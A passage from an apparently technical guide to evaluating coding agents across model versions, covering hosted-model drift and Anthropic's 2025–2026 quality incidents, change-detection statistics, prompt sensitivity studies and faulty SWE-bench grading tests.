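A second result, on recognising prime numbers, also depended on how the test was built. The first version of the study used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so testing only primes made a change in guessing look like a collapse in accuracy. The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues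 drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor such as 2 or 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many of the composites with small factors. The June version had mostly stopped working through the steps, and its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March.

Formatting can also make a newer version look better. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 in a simple agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. This was partly because the agent's software could read only replies in a set format, which the March version often failed to follow. In one case, the March version found the right answer but the software returned an error.

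The study compared two releases with different dates, so it shows what could happen to developers when an undated model name starts to refer to a newer release, but not that a pinned snapshot changed. Pinning a snapshot would only have delayed the change, because OpenAI kept each one available for just a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Faults in the serving software, August and September 2025

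In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for about a week. The third, a compiler fault in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

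Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services. Pinning a model snapshot would not have helped, because the faults were in the software that ran the weights.

Routing also spread the faults unevenly across users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), and their later messages were likely to go to the same server. One evaluator could therefore have received many bad responses while another received none. An evaluator who ran Sonnet 4 on 31 August and its successor a month later would have compared a partly broken service with a repaired one.

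Anthropic's own evaluations missed faults that users noticed in Claude. The company's explanation, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), was partly that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A coding agent that corrects its own errors still passes the task, so the resolve rate may stay the same while the number of steps rises. An evaluator looking for drift should record both. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. The company promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places.

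### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next episode left the API untouched. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced more than a month of complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
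| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change in an in-product dialog, but an evaluator running Claude Code from a script might never have seen the dialog. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change after complaints.

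The bug came from an attempt to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, which keeps the reasons for its previous edits in context. After an hour without activity, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

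An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the bug too. A benchmark task starts in a new session and runs without a break, so an hour of inactivity would almost never occur.

The length instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

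Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks behind this figure or its margin of error. Searching through many evaluations will turn up some drops by chance, so the true effect may be smaller than 3%, although the same drop in two models makes pure chance less likely. If the figure means percentage points, one sentence in a system prompt may lower the score on a 500-task benchmark by 15 tasks, which is as large as the gap between model versions A and B in the earlier example.

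Anthropic's remedies address these failures fairly directly. More of its staff will use the public build, and the company will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It will give changes that might reduce quality a trial period and release them gradually. It also gave its code-review tool access to more repositories, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the bug when given the relevant repositories.

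InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites Reddit users who reported that the length instructions were still present after their announced removal, and that Claude Code passed more work than expected to Haiku, a cheaper model. These reports are anecdotal, but an evaluator can check the logs to see which models responded.

### What the session logs showed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, an engineer named Stella Laurenzo filed a detailed complaint on GitHub, using data analysis by Ben Vanik, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted the analysis with a note that Claude had produced it. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for each edit. From 8 to 23 March it read 2.0, and a third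 of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read, up from 6%. The estimated median length of the model's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to about 600.

Anthropic's account supports part of this. A lower default effort from 4 March would reduce reasoning, and the bug from 26 March fits the complaints of forgetfulness and odd tool choices. Other claims have less support:

- The decline began too early for any of the three changes to explain it. Reads per edit were already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and the estimated length of reasoning had fallen by two thirds by the end of that month. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason. The postmortem doesn't list this as a cause. In another reply, bcherny told a user whose sessions had all run at high effort that the model seemed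 to have reasoned too little on some turns. So the postmortem may be incomplete.
- The complaint links the loss of quality to Claude Code's hiding of the model's reasoning, which spread to all sessions in the same weeks. bcherny replied that this affected only the display.
- The analysis suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The hourly figures are erratic, and the highest comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning. Reasoning was also shorter outside working hours than during them, which is the reverse of what users had suspected.

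The work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. The counts in the analysis imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. A script stopped Claude from giving up early 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user seems to have written the script in response to those failures, so the earlier zero means little. A team can use logs of everyday work to notice a problem and decide where to look, but to measure the problem's size, it has to give the agent the same tasks before and after the change.

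### Comparing samples of output

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to check whether a hosted model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the check as a statistical test of whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. One set comes from the endpoint under test, which is the address at which a vendor serves the model. The other comes from a reference, which may be the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

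The test measures how similar replies to the same prompt are within each set and between the two sets. If *k* is the similarity of two replies, the test statistic estimates

average *k* within the reference set + average *k* within the new set − 2 × average *k* between the sets.

Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the old model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the new model also match at 12, and an old and a new reply match at 8. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about 12 and the statistic about 0. The evaluator can find out how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

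In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per endpoint, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Some differed more than they would have if the provider had substituted another model.

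The test works with any endpoint that returns text, but it can miss small changes, such as a switch between two of the higher levels of numerical precision. Users of a closed model also have no published weights to compare it with, so they need replies saved earlier, which may already reflect a fault.

### Tracking token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these log probabilities to detect changes, with the single letter "x" as the prompt and a reply of one token.

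The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because a server processes several users' requests together and different requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the prompt repeatedly in each period and average the values for each token. Their statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods and *n* is the number of different tokens. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another from −1.2 to −1.0, *S* is 0.2. Shuffling the samples again shows whether a value of this size could be chance.

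To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They measured how often each method gave a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one; guessing would give 50%. The rate was 91.5% for log-probability tracking, 87.8% for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Sampling once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

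The researchers also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 probable changes. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some reassurance for people who use its pinned snapshots. All but three affected open-weight models, mostly on endpoints run by hosting companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how many of the 37 were real. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

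Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The log-probability method can also miss changes that affect only later parts of a reply, and a provider could recognise the test prompt and treat it differently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that need only text.

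None of these output tests shows whether a model has become better or worse. One of the 37 flagged changes left the probabilities the same and altered only the tokens attached to them, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Someone who detects a change still has to run a benchmark to learn whether it matters.

Tests of the API also miss changes in the harness. In March and April 2026, they could have correctly shown that Claude's endpoint was unchanged while Claude Code was getting worse. But an evaluator can record the requests that the harness sends to the model. Based on Anthropic's description, those requests should have shown the lower effort setting, the new length limit and the instruction to delete earlier reasoning, although that instruction was sent only in sessions that had been idle. Comparing these requests from one release to the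 next takes almost no effort.

### A daily benchmark of 50 tasks

Running the whole product on real tasks tests both the model and the harness, but it costs far more. MarginLab, an independent group, runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro every day, which would cost about $100 to $150 a day at API prices.

If the true resolve rate is 58%, the standard error of one day's score is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.070,

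or 7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or plus or minus 14 points, so an unchanged agent could easily score 48% one day and 68% the next. A single day's result can reveal only a very large failure.

MarginLab has also reported a fall from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 evaluations, about 13 days' worth. The standard error for a sample of that size is 1.9 points, so the fall is just over two standard errors. If the baseline were known exactly, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

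But the baseline is also an estimate. If it also came from 655 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about 14% of the time. The baseline would have to come from about 6,000 attempts for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These calculations treat every attempt as a new task drawn at random. If the tracker reuses the same tasks, the scores should vary less, because the agent solves some tasks nearly every day and others almost never. In the Qwen Code study, two attempts at the same task had different outcomes about one time in eight. At that rate, the daily margin would be about 7 points instead of 14, and a fall of 4 points between two sets of 655 attempts would be nearly three standard errors. That would be stronger evidence of a real change, but only on those tasks. Attempts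 made on the same day may also succeed or fail together if the service is slow, which increases the uncertainty again. The best guide to the uncertainty is how much the daily scores vary when nothing is known to have changed.

Testing for a change every day raises the risk of a false alarm. An evaluator who applies a 5% test to each of 30 separate days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). To keep the risk for the whole month near 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore any drop in the score smaller than about 22 percentage points on a day with 50 tasks. Rolling weekly and monthly averages are more precise, but each day's average shares most of its data with the previous day's, so one unlucky stretch can cause an alarm that lasts for days.

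Even if the fall was real, its cause would be unclear. MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, as Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* notes, so either a new harness or a change in the model could lower the score. Using the latest release suits people who want to know how the current product performs, but to find the cause of a fall, the tracker would also need to run a fixed older release.

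### Guarding a comparison against drift

An evaluator comparing two hosted versions should interleave them, running both on each task at about the same time and alternating which goes first. A slow server or temporary fault is then likely to affect both. If the evaluator runs all of version A one week and all of version B the next, anything else that changed in between could affect the comparison. If the vendor has withdrawn A, only its old scores remain, and the evaluator can't rule out drift.

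Interleaving can't show whether the evaluator's own setup has changed since an earlier test. That requires a reference configuration, an agent that stays exactly the same and runs alongside the others. The safest choice is an open-weight model on the evaluator's own server, with a fixed release of an open-source harness. If the reference agent's score falls, the likely cause is the machines, the network or the tasks. If its score holds steady while a hosted agent's score falls, the change is probably on the vendor's side. The reference agent should solve roughly half the tasks, since the score of an agent that fails nearly all of them has little room to fall.

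Suppose the hosted agent's score falls from 60% to 55% while the reference agent's falls from 50% to 46%. Subtracting one fall from the other leaves only 1 point that might be due to a change by the vendor. With equal numbers of attempts, the subtraction also makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide, because the reference score has random error too. When the reference score falls, it is usually better to look for a fault in the setup, fix it and rerun both agents.

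A team that monitors a product such as Claude Code can also test a pinned release of the harness, with reasoning effort set explicitly, alongside the newest release. If only the newest release gets worse, the cause is probably the harness. If both get worse and the reference agent doesn't, the cause is probably the endpoint, although vendors can also change some product settings from their own servers.

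The team should also decide before monitoring begins what will count as an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues mention one suitable method, the CUSUM chart, which adds up small falls over time. For a baseline of 58% and an allowance of 2 points, each day's total is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 58 − today's score − 2).

A day at 54% adds 2 points to the total, and a day at 62% subtracts 6. If daily scores have a standard error of 7 points, an alarm set at a total of 42 would give a false alarm about once in 11 months and detect a lasting fall of 4 points after about 19 days on average. If reusing the same tasks halves the standard error, the team can set the alarm at 14 and detect the same fall in about eight days on average, with a false alarm about once in 18 months. These figures are approximate and assume an accurately measured baseline, so the team has to do enough baseline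 runs first.

After an alarm, the team should estimate the size of the fall from a new set of attempts. The scores that triggered the alarm will tend to exaggerate the fall, because bad luck helped push the total over the threshold.

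## Choosing prompts when each version responds to them differently

An evaluator who has fixed the model, harness and machines still has to choose the text that the agent reads. Two versions can respond to the same text differently, so this choice can widen the gap between them, close it or reverse it. Researchers who study the effect usually vary one of three things:

- The system prompt and other standing instructions, which apply to every task. Many repositories also contain an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the model's input.
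- The user's request. It can be formal or casual, and it can include or omit details such as what the software should do.
- The code in the repository. Someone can rename variables or rearrange statements without changing what the program does.

An agent's results on one kind of prompt variation are weak evidence of how it will handle another. It may do well with casually worded requests but still perform poorly when the variable names change.

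### A prompt tuned on the old version

Suppose a team has used version A for a year. Whenever A made a typical mistake, such as skipping the tests, someone added a line to the system prompt and kept it if the results improved. When version B comes out, the team tests both versions with this prompt. Some lines may guard against mistakes that B doesn't make, and none were written to correct B's weaknesses, so the comparison is likely to underestimate B. If a vendor instead tunes a prompt on its new model and tests the old one with it, the bias favors the new model.

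*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) looked for this kind of advantage in four small models. A larger model generated advice to help each one avoid its own errors. The advice often helped the model whose errors it was based on, but helped other models only in some cases. The tasks were short coding problems, not agent work.

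A prompt optimised for one model can also work well on another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), such prompts helped the other model in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt it in 16. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for Claude 3 Haiku carried over well to Nova 2 Lite, and that adapting it brought no clear gain. But a prompt that helps both versions still biases the comparison if it helps one of them more.

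Developers rarely revise their prompts when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined code changes in open-source applications whose model had been withdrawn, and only 8% of those changes modified a prompt. Testing the new model with the old model's prompt is therefore a realistic way to predict the effect of such an upgrade, even though it is an unfair comparison of the two models.

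### Five prompting techniques and three pairs of models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested whether well-known prompting techniques keep their value when a newer model arrives. They used 218 tasks, each of which asks for one Python function from a real project, and five prompts per task. The plain prompt (zero-shot) only stated the task. The others added one of the following:

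- two examples of inputs and outputs (few-shot)
- an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought)
- examples of both correct and incorrect reasoning (contrastive chain of thought)
- an instruction to express the reasoning as code (adapted program of thought)

Six models answered every prompt three times, giving 19,620 replies. Rudyk and colleagues then dropped 23 tasks because some replies contained no usable code. The table shows how many of the remaining 195 tasks each model solved on average with the plain prompt, and how many more or fewer it solved with each technique. The older model of each pair comes first.

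| Model | Plain prompt | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Contrastive | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

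Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the benefits of prompting techniques shrank or turned negative in the newer GPT model, while Qwen models continued to benefit. Their counts support only part of this. Few-shot examples lost most of their value between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but contrastive examples helped both models about equally. The two techniques that lowered GPT-4o's score had already lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Both kinds of example hurt the older Qwen model and helped the newer one, so their benefit to Qwen was new.

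The clearest reversal is in the Mistral pair, where the instruction to reason step by step helped the older model and hurt the newer one. However, Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral 7B has about 7 billion, so the difference in size could explain the change.

Which GPT model came first depended on the prompt. GPT-4o led by one task with the plain prompt, but GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 90 to 85 with few-shot examples. GPT-4o's few-shot results ranged from 82 to 88 across the three runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

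The study is reasonable evidence that a technique's value can change from one version to the next. It is weak evidence of how large the change would be in a current agent, because its models are old and writing one function in a single reply is much simpler than agent work. In addition, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average than it did on the same 195 tasks in the study that Rudyk and colleagues were partly replicating. This difference is unexplained, and it is larger than the effect of any technique in the table, since none changed a model's score by more than about 5 points.

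### Standing instructions for agents

An instruction can matter a lot if it makes the agent do something useful that it would otherwise neglect. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on 500 tasks, many of which require information from outside the repository. The average score was 48.5% with the default prompt and 56.7% with a prompt that encouraged the agent to combine web search with coding. On 72 tasks from scientific software, the resolve rate rose from 41.7% to 61.1%, a gain of 14 tasks, but performance on building a repository from a written description hardly improved. If a newer model searched the web without being told to, its lead over GPT-5.4 could be large under the default prompt and much smaller under the search prompt.

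Other instructions have had smaller effects. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompts that added or removed test-writing changed outcomes by at most 2.6 points. That is close to the 3% drop that Anthropic linked to a length limit in Claude Code's system prompt.

Repository instruction files also seem to have little effect on the resolve rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from repositories whose developers had written such files. Files generated by language models lowered the average resolve rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%.

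The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never when the file didn't. The developers' files helped every agent except Claude Code, but one attempt at each of 138 tasks isn't enough to establish that Claude Code responds differently from the others.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17. Each agent attempted every task three times without instructions, three times with the context file in its prompt and three times with notes it could consult. Pass rates ranged from 53% to 56% for Claude Code and from 53% to 59% for Codex, with no significant differences. But Khatri calculates that a study this small would miss a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120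 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also found that the tasks most useful for detecting a prompt effect differ between agents. A task that an agent always passes or always fails can't show whether a prompt helps. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not for the other. An evaluator who picks tasks that one agent solves about half the time may find that the other solves nearly all of them under any prompt.

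Even if an instruction file leaves the resolve rate unchanged, it can affect a comparison with tight limits on time or cost. One file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. In an exploratory test on five tasks, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with this file in its prompt, instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. Products also look for different file names, so one agent may load a file called CLAUDE.md and another may not. The evaluator should remove these files or make sure both versions receive the same text.

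### Realistic requests

People usually give a coding agent much less information than a benchmark prompt contains. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests with the issue texts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the bug or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark texts were that sparse. Most of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark texts were formal.

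Kim and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite the text of 381 benchmark tasks to read like the real requests, without changing the repositories or tests. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, three times on the original texts and three times on the rewritten ones. Every model scored lower on the rewritten texts, by 4.0 to 8.0 points (6.4 on average).

Most of the ranking stayed the same, but MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. Yet the average scores in their results table give a shift of only 1.5 points, with MiMo going from 1.0 point behind to 0.5 points ahead. The change in rank is therefore weak evidence that realistic requests favour MiMo.

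The study is more convincing on why scores fell. Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on further prompt variants to separate the effects of style and content. Casual wording that kept all the original information made no difference to bug fixes on average and lowered the score on feature requests by 1.8 points, with no statistically significant change for any individual model. Removing the description of how the software should behave from bug-fix requests lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points on average, and the fall was significant for all four models. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's environment and other extras lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. For feature requests, omitting the reason for wanting the feature lowered the score by 3.4 points on average, but the fall was significant for only one model.

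An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026), also rewrote benchmark issues as the kind of requests developers type, a method it calls benchmark mutation. As Kim and colleagues point out, the rewrites changed several properties of the text at once, so it is hard to tell whether the new wording or the missing information affected the scores.

Rewording a request can also change how a program is written without changing whether it works. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to coding prompts for four older models and measured how similar the resulting programs were in structure, from 0 to 1 (identical). On 22 open-ended tasks, programs generated from the same unaltered prompt had an average similarity of 0.7. Changing a tenth of the prompt lowered the average to below 0.5.

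Paleyes and colleagues deliberately didn't test whether the programs worked. Structural differences matter to people who review and maintain the code, but they don't show whether it works. Two programs can correctly sum a list even if one uses a loop and the other a built-in function. One of two otherwise identical programs can fail because it uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt changes the resolve rate therefore has to run the tests.

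### Equivalent code

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) kept the requests unchanged and rewrote the repositories. It used software to rename variables, swap the branches of if-statements and insert code that never runs, among other changes. It tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent attempted a task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten copies.

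The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro, and three tasks caused about two thirds of it. The effect on a model also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. These results cover only the 54 tasks that Mahmud and colleagues chose, and the pattern might differ on other tasks.

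Rewritten code is a useful extra check when comparing versions. If B outperforms A on the original repositories but not on equivalent rewritten copies, its lead may depend on superficial features of the code. However, neither this study nor the others on agents directly compared an old and a new release of the same model. These studies show that models can respond differently to the same change, but not how often this happens between successive versions.

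### When a rewrite changes the task

An evaluator can check whether a new request only rewords the original by asking whether exactly the same patches would be correct for both. Suppose the original issue reports that a program crashes on an empty file and should return an empty list instead. "It dies on empty files, should just give back an empty list" is a rewording, but "It dies on empty files, fix it" is not, because a clear error message would also be a reasonable fix. The hidden tests still accept only the empty list, so the agent has to guess what they require.

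The 8-point fall after Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour is therefore partly due to the change in task. The new task is still worth testing because people do leave the desired behaviour out of their requests, although in real use the agent could ask what they want. If B does better on it, B may be better at inferring what users want, or may just guess the original developer's choice more often. The evaluator should report these results separately from those for reworded prompts.

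Rewritten code needs a similar check. Mahmud and colleagues tried each type of change on three projects and found that every test gave the same result as before, but they didn't test every rewritten copy. Running the existing tests on each copy before the agents start would catch most accidental changes in behaviour. Even a copy that behaves identically can be harder to work on. Some copies contained unused code with words from the issue text, which misled agents that searched for those words and made it harder to find where to make the same repair.

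A new standing instruction can change the conditions of the task as well as the wording of the prompt, for example by allowing the agent to search the web or skip the tests.

### The gap under two prompts

In the earlier example, version A resolved 60% of the tasks and version B 63%. Suppose that those scores came from prompt 1, and that the evaluator then runs both versions again with prompt 2:

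| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 52% | −8 |
| Version B | 63% | 66% | +3 |
| Gap (B − A) | 3 | 14 | +11 |

The average gap is (3 + 14) / 2 = 8.5 points. The interaction between version and prompt is 14 − 3 = 11 points, which equals the difference between the two versions' responses to the new prompt, 3 − (−8). On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 11 points is 55 tasks.

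B leads under both prompts, so the evidence that it is better is stronger than with one prompt, but the size of its lead is much less certain. An evaluator could make the lead look large by publishing only the 14-point gap, or small by publishing only the 3-point gap. The evaluator should therefore choose the prompts before seeing any scores and report the result for each one.

### Three policies for choosing prompts

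The simplest policy is to run both versions with the same prompt. This shows a team what to expect if it upgrades without rewriting its instructions. A team using prompt 1, for example, can expect a gain of about 3 points. A short prompt that nobody has tuned on either version is fairer for comparing the models themselves, but it can still favour one of them, since some models need more guidance than others.

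**Separate tuning.** An evaluator can instead compare the versions after putting the same amount of work into each one's prompt. Both versions start from the same untuned prompt and get the same number of candidate prompts, test runs and hours of human effort. The evaluator uses one set of tasks to pick the best prompt for each version, then scores each version with its chosen prompt on held-out tasks, which were not used to pick it. If the tuning selects prompt 1 for A and prompt 2 for B, and the scores in the table come from held-out tasks, the gap is 66 − 60 = 6 points.

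The held-out tasks are necessary because the winning prompt often owes part of its score to chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of a prompt as a ranking subject to random error. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts once each on the same 50 tasks, and the outcome of a task changes between attempts about one time in eight, as in the Qwen Code study. The best prompt would then appear about 5 points better than the average one by chance alone. Testing ten candidates on 50 tasks for two versions also takes 1,000 attempts before the real comparison begins.

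If many people will use the agent with their own instructions, the evaluator can sample those instructions and run both versions with each one. The results estimate the average gap between the versions and how much it varies across users. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses data of this kind, from 15 models and 100 prompt variants per subject, to separate variation between prompts from variation between questions. The sample has to represent the prompts of interest. Ten paraphrases of one prompt show how much the wording matters, but not how the versions would compare under instructions from ten different teams.

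With a fixed budget, it is better to try many prompts once than a few prompts many times. Mahmud and colleagues derive a formula for rewritten repositories that also applies here. Let *R* be the total number of benchmark runs for each version, *K* the number of runs with each prompt, *σ*² the variance of the true gap between prompts, and *ν* the variance that reruns with the same prompt would produce. The variance of the estimated average gap is

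(*Kσ*² + *ν*) / *R*.

Suppose the true gap between versions has a standard deviation of 7 points across prompts, and rerun noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten prompts used once each, the standard error is √((49 + 4) / 10) = 2.3 points. With two prompts used five times each, it is √((5 × 49 + 4) / 10) = 5.0 points, although the number of runs is the same. Repeating a prompt reduces only the rerun noise, which is the smaller part of the uncertainty here.

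A team that can test only two prompts could use its current prompt and a short, untuned one. If B leads by a similar amount under both, prompt choice is less likely to explain the lead. If B leads only under the untuned prompt, the team should try revising its own prompt for B before rejecting the upgrade.

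## Checking that the tests grade what they claim to grade

The hidden tests that grade an agent's patch can reject a correct patch (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and neither error is visible in the resolve rate.

### Four faults and a case of each

Most grading errors come from faults in the task. Three common faults cause tests to reject correct work, and weak tests let incorrect work pass.

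- Overly strict tests insist on a detail that a correct patch doesn't need. In a task from pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, the issue asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. As OpenAI points out, the issue text never mentions the name, so a patch that draws the right diagrams with a differently named function fails.
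- A requirement can be missing from the description. One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described repair correctly and failed anyway.
- Weak tests leave part of the change unchecked. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, asks for a new cache. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that its tests cover only the error cases, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.
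- A misleading description points the agent to behaviour that the tests reject. In a task about converting a table of contents to Markdown, a simple text format, the examples in the description begin with one space. The hidden tests expect two. An agent that copies the examples exactly fails, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for functions that the description left out in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

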